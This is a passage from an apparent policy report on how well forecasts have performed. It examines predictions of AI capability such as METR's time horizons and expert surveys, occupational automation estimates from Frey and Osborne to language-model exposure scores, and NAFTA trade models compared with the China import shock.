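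A two-year wait can't explain the larger errors. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey in which over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median answer of about 2054 to a similar question. Todd, who writes about AI timelines and expected fast progress, had put the chance at 7 percent by the end of 2027.

The forecast that most influenced Mayland came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. He was nearly right about the date, but a competitor, OpenAI, solved one first. A week before publishing the proof, OpenAI set its new model to work on all six open problems, and its researcher Noam Brown said "We didn't expect it to solve any", according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium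 Prize problem* (2026). The company ran up to 10,000 copies of the model at once for about 88 hours and spent millions of dollars on computing. Someone who had correctly predicted how good the model would be could still have failed to predict the result because they didn't expect anyone to spend so much on running it.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Researchers' forecasts of more general abilities have also moved. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task shifted by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used nearly the same questions as the year before, so the wording does not explain the change. The sample might explain part of it, because the organisers recruited researchers who had published in six venues instead of two and got about four times as many responses. OpenAI also released ChatGPT between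 the two surveys.

The medians also depend on how analysts process the answers. Each researcher gives a few pairs of years and probabilities, and an analyst fits a curve to each person's answers and then combines the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement.

On Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of many volunteers, the median date for artificial general intelligence moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues. Forecasters should revise their predictions, even by a lot, when they learn something important. But if forecasts already reflected everything people knew, new evidence would move them later about as often as earlier. A long series of revisions in one direction suggests that forecasters repeatedly gave too little weight to the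 trend they were watching.

Other groups still expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be decades away. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on answers from April and May, reports that the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the LEAP panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050. LEAP defined AGI as a system that beats nine out of ten professionals at almost all the non-physical work in every desk occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. Metaculus uses an easier test, which accounts for some of the 17-year difference between the two forecasts.

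### Extrapolating METR's time horizon

The evaluation organisation METR measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same ones. Models tend to fail more often as tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds in half its attempts. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour, and METR reported that the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

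If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

H = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Starting from one hour in March 2025 and doubling every seven months, the horizon should have reached about 7.2 hours (2^(20/7)) by November 2026, 20 months later. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The old trend would not have reached 27 hours until about December 2027.

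The comparison is imperfect because METR measured the 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, but progress had already sped up before then. Sarma and colleagues cite METR's December 2025 estimate of nearly five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, when the old trend implied about 2.4 hours. They note that if the faster pace continued, AI could do week-long projects by late 2026 or early 2027 rather than in the late 2020s. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a horizon of 27 hours in November 2026 would reach 40 hours, a normal working week, in January 2027.

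Experts who knew about the acceleration still underestimated it. In the spring of 2026, LEAP asked experts how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median prediction was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. Horizons at 80 percent success are much shorter than the usual ones, so a usual horizon of 27 hours does not mean that a firm can rely on AI to complete three days of work.

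The 7.2-hour figure assumes that progress continues at the same pace, which may not hold if AI takes over part of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined the company's internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If METR is right, a doubling time estimated before AI did much of the research will be too long, for the same reason that Lucas distrusted fixed numbers estimated under an old policy.

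### Predictions that came too early

In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. The Forecasting Research Institute estimated that driverless cars provided 0.27 percent of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. LEAP's median expert expected 7.3 percent in 2027, a 27-fold increase in about three years. Mayland assumed the share would double every year, which gives 2.2 percent in 2027. He thought the other forecasters had paid too little attention to manufacturing and city-by-city regulations.

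AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions. Five had come due by September 2026, and four were wrong because the dates they gave were too early. These included Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, one by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would soon write 90 percent of code, and one about radiologists. The four-in-five failure rate is not representative of such predictions, because the site selects the most prominent ones, and forecasts of dramatic change within a year or two attract the most attention. Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic about the past 18 months. He estimates that what they predicted for six months ahead took six to 18 months.

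The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, also predicted faster progress than occurred in 2025. It describes AI automating AI research and then far surpassing people by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario and found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as predicted, which they later revised to about 75 percent. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, a development that the scenario places a year away would take about 18 months. This error is much smaller than that of the superforecasters, who gave the Olympiad result a 2.3 percent chance.

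Errors in both directions also appear in a survey from around the start of 2025, in which 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress, made forecasts for the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives these results:

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
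| Fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Extremely hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

Survey respondents predicted AI test results well, partly because new results came out while the survey was open. They were less accurate about revenue and public concern. Revenue was nearly double their forecast, even though most of them expected AI to transform the world within 15 years. An outdated starting figure explains some of the gap, but revenue also grew almost fivefold in a year. Their forecast of public concern was about three times too high.

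### RAND's criticisms

One of the main criticisms in the RAND review by Sarma and colleagues is that benchmarks become saturated. Once models answer nearly every question correctly, a benchmark can't measure further progress. FrontierMath was designed to be extremely difficult, but Todd reports that by September 2026 the best score had risen from 2 to 94 percent in less than two years. Test questions also leak into the data that developers use to train models, and developers work hardest on the tests that people watch. A forecaster can therefore predict a score correctly and still learn little about what AI can do elsewhere.

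The shortage of resolved forecasts is harder to fix. The tournament's 38 resolved questions all concern the few years after 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on those questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so the results did not help identify whom to believe about the more distant future. More of its questions resolve in 2030, which is late for a government deciding what to do now.

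Unclear definitions can make people seem to disagree when they are answering different questions. Researchers in the 2023 survey predicted that the full automation of labour would come 69 years after machines that outperform people at every task, although the two sound almost equivalent. Sarma and colleagues recommend separating three dates: when a capability first exists, when products widely include it, and when it measurably changes the economy or society. A computer scientist who predicts artificial general intelligence by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right. But clearer definitions would not remove the disagreement among people who look at the same data.

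Forecasts can also change what they predict. A prediction that powerful AI is near attracts investment, which may make it arrive sooner. The companies that invest the most often make the boldest predictions, so Sarma and colleagues warn against treating heavy investment as independent confirmation of those predictions. Expectations also influenced the Navier–Stokes proof, which OpenAI began attempting after rumours that somebody had already solved two of the prize problems, according to The Pioneer. A prediction of danger might instead lead governments to slow AI development.

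Sarma and colleagues want influential forecasting models to be tested by organisations independent of the companies whose future the models predict, as happens with climate and macroeconomic models. The testers would challenge the assumptions, vary the inputs and compare the predictions with events. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, which estimates when developers will be able to afford as much computation as a human brain performs, needs this kind of testing. Its median date was about 2050, but modest changes to one biological estimate shift that date by decades.

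The published graph of expected time horizons for *AI 2027* contained an error. Actual progress was a third slower than the graph showed, but 4 percent faster than the central path of the model behind it. A reader who relied on the graph would have concluded that the forecast had failed.

### What capability forecasts can support

Trends in measured quantities are useful over a year or two if the forecaster uses more than one plausible rate. From a horizon of 27 hours in November 2026, a seven-month doubling time gives about 89 hours a year later, or a little over two working weeks, and a 3.6-month doubling time gives about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. An agency that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities should therefore have tasks ready that take a skilled person at least two months. It does not need to know which rate is right, because preparing tasks that turn out to be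 too long is a small problem compared with having no test that the best models fail.

Forecasts can also stop a government from dismissing a possibility. Sarma and colleagues compare them to the contingencies that defence planners prepare for without first agreeing on the odds. The record since 2022 supports using forecasts this way, because several developments that skilled forecasters thought unlikely happened within a few years. It gives much less support to building a budget around a single predicted year for artificial general intelligence.

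Even an accurate capability forecast leaves out most of what a labour ministry needs to know. Todd greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics but correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026. A time horizon measures success on tasks with clear instructions and checkable results, while a job also includes dealing with customers, colleagues and mistakes.

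## Predictions of job losses by occupation

To find out which workers may lose their jobs, researchers have scored occupations by how much of the work machines could do. The best-known estimate, from *The Future of Employment* (2013) by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, put 47 percent of American jobs at high risk of automation. Researchers soon applied their scores to Germany, Japan, Australia and many other countries. Over the next five years, employment in the American high-risk occupations grew.

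### How 70 judgements became 47 percent

Frey and Osborne used O*NET, an American government database that describes the tasks and skills in about 900 occupations. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read the descriptions of 70 occupations and labeled each one 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. They chose the occupations they were most confident about, and labeled 37 of the 70 as 1.

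To score the rest, they assumed that three kinds of work would hold machines back: handling objects in awkward settings, creative work, and dealing with people. They chose nine O*NET ratings to represent these, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. A statistical classifier then learned how the nine ratings differed between the occupations marked 1 and those marked 0. For each of 702 occupations it calculated a number f from the ratings and turned it into a probability:

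probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

In Frey and Osborne's model, an f of 0 gives a 50 percent probability of automation and an f of 0.85 gives 70 percent. They classed occupations above 70 percent as high-risk. These occupations employed 47 percent of American workers in 2010, or about 65 million people.

They tested the classifier by training it on half of the 70 labels and checking it against the other half. Given one occupation marked 1 and another marked 0, it ranked them correctly about 89 percent of the time. The test shows that the experts' opinions followed a pattern, not that they were right. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, point out that the experts had marked accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although their work includes interviewing staff and advising on financial systems. The share of jobs at high risk also depends heavily on the cut-off.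 Coelli and Borland calculate that it is 64 percent with a cut-off of 50 percent and 31 percent with a cut-off of 90 percent.

Frey and Osborne claimed less than most people who quoted them. They wrote that machines could potentially do these jobs after "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and that they were not estimating how many jobs would actually be lost. They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and any new jobs. But they also suggested reading the scores as a rough timeline, with the highest-scoring occupations going relatively soon, so it was partly reasonable to read the figure as a forecast. Osborne and Frey wrote in *Automation and the future of work* (2018) that it "wasn't even a prediction", but Frey told the New Statesman that it was "the most methodologically solid prediction out there".

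### From 47 percent to 9 percent

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, combined the 2013 scores with an international survey in which people report what they do at work. For the American respondents, they estimated how the automation score varied with those tasks and with characteristics such as education and income, then used these estimates to give each worker a new score. Only 9 percent of American workers scored 70 percent or more.

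The 2013 score for bookkeeping clerks is 98 percent, so all of them count as high risk. But Arntz and colleagues found that only 24 percent of clerks do no group work and have no face-to-face contact. If either were enough to protect a job, only that 24 percent would be at risk. In the actual model, either one lowers a worker's score but does not rule out automation. Among retail salespeople, whose 2013 score is 92 percent, only 4 percent do neither.

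Neither count gives the number of clerks an employer would still need. Suppose software does the work that fills 60 percent of each clerk's hours, leaving the meetings and queries. No clerk's job is fully automatable, yet 40 clerks could now do the work of 100. Employers can also redesign the work. A list of a lamplighter's tasks would have included carrying a ladder and climbing lampposts. Engineers eliminated both tasks, without automating either, by installing electric lights that were switched on from a substation.

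Coelli and Borland doubt that differences between workers in the same occupation explain most of the drop from 47 to 9 percent. The survey data identify only 39 broad groups of occupations. A group might be made up equally of two occupations, one scored at 95 percent and the other at 35. If the survey answers don't distinguish between them, every worker gets about 65 percent, and the share at high risk falls from half to zero. Arntz and colleagues estimated which score best fits each worker, which should reduce this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

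Osborne and Frey also objected, rightly it seems, that the 9 percent estimate uses sex, education and income as inputs, so a female taxi driver with a doctorate comes out safer from self-driving cars than a man who has driven a taxi for decades. A later OECD study left out such characteristics and put 14 percent of jobs across its member countries at high risk. Another 32 percent had an estimated risk between 50 and 70 percent, so lowering the cut-off for high risk from 70 to 50 percent would raise the OECD's figure to 46 percent. The differences between the 9, 14 and 47 percent estimates mostly reflect statistical choices.

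### What happened to the high-risk occupations

Coelli and Borland compared the scores with American employment growth from 2013 to 2018. High-risk occupations grew by about 7.4 percent and the others by 10.9 percent. An occupation scored at 100 percent grew by 6.6 percentage points less than one scored at zero, but most of that difference disappeared once they accounted for whether the work was routine, a distinction economists had used since 2003. This simpler classification predicted growth better than the 702 separate probabilities. Routine office and sales jobs grew by about 1 percent, while other groups grew by 11 or 12 percent.

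Predictions for individual occupations could be badly wrong. The number of personal care aides, whom the classifier put at high risk, nearly doubled in those five years. IndustryWeek reports that insurance underwriters, which had the highest risk score, grew by 16.4 percent from 2013 to the end of 2021, while recreational therapists, which had the lowest, shrank by 8.9 percent. Across all occupations, the correlation between risk and employment growth was −0.26, so the scores accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in growth. A Bureau of Labor Statistics article (2022) examined occupations that writers on automation had often named as vulnerable and found little sign that they were losing jobs faster than before the recent advances in AI.

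This is only a partial test of the 2013 scores, because the two decades they cover don't end until 2033. An occupation can also grow while more of its workers lose their jobs, so *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (2023) used American unemployment insurance records from 2010 to 2020. No single set of exposure scores predicted unemployment risk, but several sets combined did.

The 2013 forecast was more wrong about which skills would be hard to automate than about timing. Frey and Osborne advised workers to acquire creative and social skills, and rated journalists, software engineers and scientists as low-risk. A worker who followed this advice by retraining as a programmer would have moved towards the work that language models now do best. In *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023), Frey and Osborne accepted that AI could already do many social tasks that don't require meeting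 in person, and expected telemarketers, travel agents and call-centre operators to "vanish". They still thought that language models might be close to their limits, but progress since then has refuted this.

### Exposure to language models

Newer scores, such as the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues that supplied Acemoglu's exposure figure, measure how much AI could affect an occupation, whether by replacing workers or by helping them. Another group matched AI applications to the abilities each job requires, but *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) warns that the people who did the matching relied on general impressions. An older index, described in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), averages 23 factors, including how much harm a mistake would do. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) uses language models to rate occupations, which makes the ratings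 easy to repeat as AI improves.

An exposure score does not tell a ministry whether employment will rise or fall. Suppose AI lets a call-centre agent handle 25 percent more calls. Each call then takes 20 percent less labour, and suppose its price falls by 20 percent too. The effect on jobs depends on how many more calls companies pay for:

| Rise in demand for each 1 percent fall in price | Change in calls | Change in jobs |
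|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | +12% | −11% |
| 1% | +25% | 0% |
| 1.5% | +40% | +12% |

The agents' exposure is the same in every row. Economists call the last case the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines increased the use of coal. Demand can also stop growing while automation continues, so an occupation can gain jobs for years and then lose them.

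Employers may also give people other work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics article gives the example of legal staff who spend less time reviewing documents and more on other tasks, some of them new. Slow adoption can delay all of these effects.

### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his research on neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps within ten, a period that ended in autumn 2026.

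Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American training programmes had offered a record 1,208 radiology places that year. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48 percent more than in 2015. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had been speaking only about analysing images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on work such as talking to patients and other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If AI read every image perfectly and nobody had to check it, a radiologist could handle about 56 percent more patients. Ageing populations and cheaper scans could increase demand enough to absorb much of that gain. Hospitals also need somebody to take legal responsibility for a diagnosis.

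AI may still reduce the number of radiologists, and a system that could also discuss results with other doctors would affect far more than 36 percent of their time. But training an American radiologist takes about five years after medical school, so a health ministry that stopped training radiologists in 2016, as Hinton advised, would have been short of them by the early 2020s, when hospitals wanted more.

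### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest evidence that some people have already lost work to language models comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used data on millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI and tracked employment in each age group from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 to mid-2025.

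Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to the least exposed ones, even in comparisons within the same firm. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew, and pay hardly changed. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI, and were small or absent where people mostly use it for help. A measure of exposure alone would not have distinguished between these two groups of occupations.

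Critics point out that American interest rates rose sharply in 2022, that technology companies had overhired during the pandemic, and that some of the decline began before many firms could have reorganised their work around ChatGPT. Comparing jobs within a firm removes any shock that affects all its staff equally, but a firm short of money may stop hiring programmers and keep hiring receptionists. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the pattern remains when they exclude technology companies and jobs that people can do from home. This makes AI a more likely cause, but it does not show how much of the 13 percent decline is due to AI.

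By contrast, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours, and ruled out average effects of more than a percent or two. The two findings are compatible if firms keep the staff they have and hire fewer beginners, since beginners are a small part of any occupation. The United States may also differ from Denmark, though Carollo and colleagues found only small overall effects in the American data too.

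If the American result is right, forecasts by occupation are too coarse because they group 23-year-old programmers with 45-year-old ones. The Anthropic Institute's model is coarser still, with only two groups of workers. Layoff counts also leave out graduates who are never hired. A labour ministry would notice the problem sooner by tracking firms' hiring of people under 25 in each occupation.

### Call centres

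Call-centre work is a good test of the claim that jobs exposed to AI will disappear, because language models can do much of it and firms adopted them early. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) puts worldwide employment 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Employment fell year over year in each of the last eight quarters, most steeply in the latest, after 62 quarters without a year-over-year fall.

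The decline began in rich countries, where companies can also cut jobs by moving them abroad, but that does not reduce the world total. Revelio Labs also found that in middle-income countries, call-centre employment grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or fell while other office work kept growing. A general slowdown is therefore an unlikely explanation. Even so, a fall of about 2 percent a year does not mean the occupation is close to disappearing.

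In the Philippines, call-centre employment nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*. This is weaker evidence against job losses than it sounds, because most of those nine years came before companies had chatbots that could handle customers, and 2 million is about the size of the whole Philippine outsourcing industry, which also does accounting and other back-office work.

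The Philippines could also be gaining jobs because of AI while the world as a whole loses them. The economist Emma Harrington suggested to Fortune (2026) that companies can trade labour across borders more easily when AI removes language barriers. Earlier research found that automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5 percent. With a similar tool, a call-centre agent in Manila could take over work from one in Ohio, which would add jobs in the Philippines until the software could handle calls without a human agent.

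For workers, the next job matters as much as the total number of jobs lost. Revelio Labs found that only 10.8 percent of call-centre workers in middle-income countries who change jobs move into technical support, customer success (helping business clients use a product), or software and data, where median pay is 7 to 13 percent higher. Half move to other customer-service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay, and language models can do much of that work too.

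## Trade models and the workers who lost from imports

Where people go after losing a job was also a central question in forecasts about free trade. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which took effect in 1994, removed most tariffs between the United States, Canada and Mexico. Economists who advised governments on it mainly used computable general equilibrium (CGE) models, in which workers who lose their jobs to imports move to other industries. Later research on imports from China found that many American workers did not move, and that the places where they lived were still worse off almost a decade after the surge in imports levelled off.

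### How the NAFTA models worked

A computable general equilibrium (CGE) model divides each country's economy into industries that buy from one another, as a carmaker buys steel. *Quantitative Trade Models* (Kehoe, Pujolas and Rossbach, 2016) describes a typical version, in which each industry also uses labour and capital, and one representative household per country supplies both and spends the income. The modeller sets the model's parameters so that it reproduces the data for a base year. To study a trade agreement, the modeller lowers the tariffs and computes the new prices and wages at which supply equals demand in every market.

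The change in trade depends heavily on one number for each industry. Most of the NAFTA models treated goods from different countries as different products, so a Mexican shirt was an imperfect substitute for an American one. In a simple version,

imports / domestic purchases = b × (domestic price / import price)^σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between imported and domestic goods, the import price includes the tariff, and b is a constant that makes the equation match the base year. Suppose the tariff on shirts is 10 percent and other prices stay the same. Removing the tariff raises the ratio of imports to domestic purchases by 33 percent if σ is 3 (1.1³) and more than doubles it if σ is 8.

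In a standard trade model, cheaper imports take sales from American shirtmakers, who then need fewer workers. Wages and prices adjust until growing industries, such as machinery exporters, have hired everyone the shirtmakers let go. Most of these models are static, which means they compare the economy before and after this adjustment and leave out the time in between. They usually have a single national labour market, so a textile worker in North Carolina can take a job in Seattle at no cost.

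*Estimating the Effects of NAFTA* (Arnold 1993) surveyed 19 studies for the Congressional Budget Office. Those that included new investment mostly estimated gains of 0 to 0.3 percent of GDP for the United States and 3 to 13 percent for Mexico. The American effects were small because American tariffs were already low and Mexico's economy was about 4 percent the size of the American economy. Most of the estimated changes in American wages were below 1 percent, and Arnold expected workers in shrinking industries to be "hurt temporarily". The survey did not cover effects on individual states or regions.

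Arnold used three of the studies to calculate how much American GDP would rise each year for every job that moved from a shrinking industry to a growing one. The estimates were $342,000, $92,000 and $35,000, and Arnold distrusted the highest. All three assume that the worker moves to the growing industry. The lowest estimated gain would disappear if each of those workers permanently produced $35,000 less a year.

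Economists knew about this gap at the time. Kehoe and Kehoe (1995), in *Capturing NAFTA's Impact With Applied General Equilibrium Models*, said that how the labour force adjusted would probably affect the gains from NAFTA but was hard to include in a static model.

### Predicted and actual trade

Timothy Kehoe, who had built models of this kind, later compared several of them with what happened. Kehoe (2003), in *An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models*, found that three of the most prominent had "drastically underestimated" NAFTA's effect on trade. Kehoe (2014), in *The Challenge of Predicting the Impact of Trade Reform*, extended the comparison to 2009. The table shows some results for Horacio Sobarzo's model, given as changes in Mexico's imports from the United States and Canada relative to Mexican GDP. The last column comes from a simple rule that Kehoe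 and two co-authors later developed.

| Industry | Actual change, 1989–2009 | Sobarzo's model | Later rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | +218.5% | −2.7% | +115.9% |
| Food | +128.8% | −5.0% | +94.7% |
| Machinery (non-electrical) | +115.8% | +20.7% | +76.9% |
| Metal products | +94.8% | +9.5% | +90.9% |
| Clothing | +29.2% | +4.5% | +107.9% |
| Wood | +2.9% | +11.7% | +65.6% |
| Petroleum | −71.2% | −6.8% | +68.1% |

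Sobarzo's model predicted a fall in nine of 21 industries, but only petroleum fell. Across all 21, the correlation between predicted and actual changes, weighted by industry size, was −0.12, about as good as ranking the industries at random.

Kehoe attributed much of the error to how modellers estimate what a country is good at producing. They infer it from what the country already exports while the tariffs are in place. If Mexico imports hardly any Canadian scissors, the modeller assumes that Canada is bad at producing them, and the model predicts that removing the tariff will raise those tiny imports by a third. But trade actually grew disproportionately in products that countries had barely traded before. Of the 1,855 products that Canada exported to Mexico, 1,326 together made up only 10 percent of the trade.

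Kehoe's rule predicts faster growth for industries where such products make up more of the trade. Its predictions have a correlation of 0.47 with the data in the table's full list. Its prediction for petroleum was badly wrong, and Kehoe acknowledges that no theory yet explains why the rule works.

Much of the change in trade over those twenty years had other causes. Kehoe's own model of Spain shows how much other causes can matter. In 1986 Spain joined the European Community and introduced a value-added tax. When Kehoe and his co-authors entered only the new policies, the model's predictions of price changes had a correlation of −0.08 with the data. Adding other events of that year, including a fall in oil prices, raised it to 0.94. But the policies alone were enough to predict the changes in government revenue, with a correlation of 0.99, and economists had built the model to answer a question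 about revenue. A CGE model can therefore be useful to a finance ministry even when it predicts prices poorly.

Newer trade models may better predict changes in individual industries. In *Predicting the Effects of NAFTA*, Shikher built a model in which firms in the same industry differ in productivity, and set its parameters with data from 1989. For trade between the United States and each of its two neighbours, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in import shares was 0.95, compared with 0.31 for a leading model from before NAFTA. The older model used an elasticity of about 3, while Shikher's equivalent number was 8.28. When Shikher lowered it to 3, the average predicted change fell from 43 to 10 percent, well below the actual 36, but the correlation only dropped to 0.87. This suggests that the low elasticity mostly made the older model's predictions too small. Among that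 model's parameters, its poor estimates of non-tariff barriers, such as quotas, caused the most error in the pattern across industries.

Shikher designed this test knowing how NAFTA had turned out, so it is less convincing than a forecast. Kehoe doubted that the newer models, as economists had built them so far, would be more helpful than those of the 1990s. Kehoe and colleagues also took a standard model that many governments still use and tested it on eight trade flows affected by agreements from the 2000s. The average correlation between its predictions and the outcomes was zero, although its elasticities averaged about 7. The rule based on little-traded products had an average correlation of 0.49. A labour ministry that used the standard model to choose which industries' workers to retrain would have done little better than choosing at random.

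### Towns exposed to Chinese imports

Even with a perfect forecast for each industry, the ministry would not have known what happens to workers after a factory closes. The best evidence comes from the rapid growth in imports from China after the United States gave it permanent normal trade relations in 2000 and it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) describes how the competition overwhelmed whole American industries, such as textiles and furniture.

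The same three economists had measured the damage in *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013). They divided the United States into commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work, and estimated each zone's exposure to Chinese imports from the industries it started with. Suppose furniture imports from China rise by $1 billion. A zone with 50,000 workers and 5 percent of the country's furniture workers is assigned $50 million of that increase, or $1,000 per worker. A zone of the same size with 0.1 percent of the furniture workers is assigned $1 million, or $20 per worker.

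Comparing the two zones directly could mislead, because American imports also rise for reasons within the United States. In a housing boom, people buy more furniture from both China and local factories, which would make imports look harmless. If American factories were failing for other reasons, imports would wrongly appear to be the cause. Autor and colleagues therefore used only the part of the rise they could predict from China's sales of the same goods to other rich countries. Those sales mostly reflect China's growing ability to produce, though the method would still give wrong results if demand or technology had changed in the same way in all rich countries.

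Between 1990 and 2007, exposed zones had higher unemployment, lower wages and fewer people in the labour force. Payments for unemployment, disability, retirement and healthcare also rose sharply there. Autor and colleagues attribute a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment over the period to Chinese imports. However, a comparison between zones cannot detect effects that all zones share, such as cheaper goods. Turning the results into a national total requires assuming that a zone with no exposure would have lost no jobs.

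These losses persisted, although the NAFTA models implied that they would fade as people found other work. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that employment and income per person were still lower in exposed zones in 2019, nine years after import competition had levelled off. Imports had reduced manufacturing jobs by 1.54 per 100 working-age people, which was 55 percent of the actual fall. The share of people with any job fell 86 percent as much as the share with manufacturing jobs, whereas it would have hardly changed if the workers had moved into other industries. Autor and colleagues also found that population and other kinds of employment changed little, and that earnings fell most among low-wage workers.

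*Places versus People* (2025), which they wrote with Maggie Jones and Bradley Setzler, used records that follow individual workers and found that the exposed areas recovered more than their workers did. By 2019 these areas had more jobs in total than before the shock. Most of the new jobs were in services such as healthcare and retail. They went largely to young adults and immigrants, and few former factory workers moved into them.

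### How a national gain can hide a local loss

In a hypothetical country, 1,000 workers each earn $50,000 a year. Milltown has 100 of them, including 20 in a furniture factory, and Portville has the other 900. Imported furniture then closes the factory but saves every worker $1,000 a year.

If the 20 furniture workers can move to Portville and earn $50,000 there, nobody loses, and national income, measured by what it can buy, rises by $1 million, or 2 percent. If they instead stay in Milltown and find only casual work at $20,000, the country loses $600,000 in wages but still saves $1 million on furniture, so it gains 0.8 percent. Portville is then 2 percent better off, but Milltown is 10 percent worse off, and each former furniture worker has lost $29,000 a year.

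The assumption that workers move freely hides Milltown's loss and makes the national gain two and a half times too large. If the factory had employed 34 people instead of 20, the country as a whole would have been slightly worse off.

People have reasons to stay in Milltown even when moving to Portville would raise their pay by $30,000 a year. Houses in Milltown sell for little once the factory has closed, a spouse may still have a job there, and grandparents may look after the children. A furniture maker may also lack the skills that Portville's employers want.

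Defenders of free trade can accept all of this and still argue that the model is right about trade being worth having. Portville gains $900,000 a year, which is enough to compensate the 20 workers in full and leave $320,000 over, and they see helping the losers as a separate job for the government. This is a fair defence of the trade policy, but the government can't use the model to plan the compensation because it is built on the assumption that nobody will need any.

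### Models with regions and moving costs

Trade economists responded by building models in which it is hard for workers to move. An influential example, *Trade and Labor Market Dynamics* (Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro, 2019), covers 22 industries in each of the 50 American states. Workers in the model weigh the pay and prices in other places against the difficulty of moving, and some stay where they are or stop working. The paper estimates that competition from China eliminated about 550,000 American manufacturing jobs, or 16 percent of the decline between 2000 and 2007. It also estimates that Americans as a whole became about 0.2 percent better off, with effects that varied considerably between local labour markets.

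The model's results support both sides of the argument, since the national gain was positive but small and adjustment took years. The added detail made the model less like the NAFTA models in the most important respect. It kept their main advantage, an explicit account of how cheaper imports affect the whole economy, which a comparison between towns cannot provide.

Adding moving costs to trade models has not closed the gap between their predictions and the data, however. In 2021, Autor and colleagues measured income differences between local labour markets that were much larger than standard trade models predict. Even with generous estimates of what consumers saved, they found that a substantial share of commuting zones had probably become poorer in absolute terms. The models may still assume that moving is easier than it is. They may also leave out some of the ways a factory closure harms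 a town, such as lower spending in local shops.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

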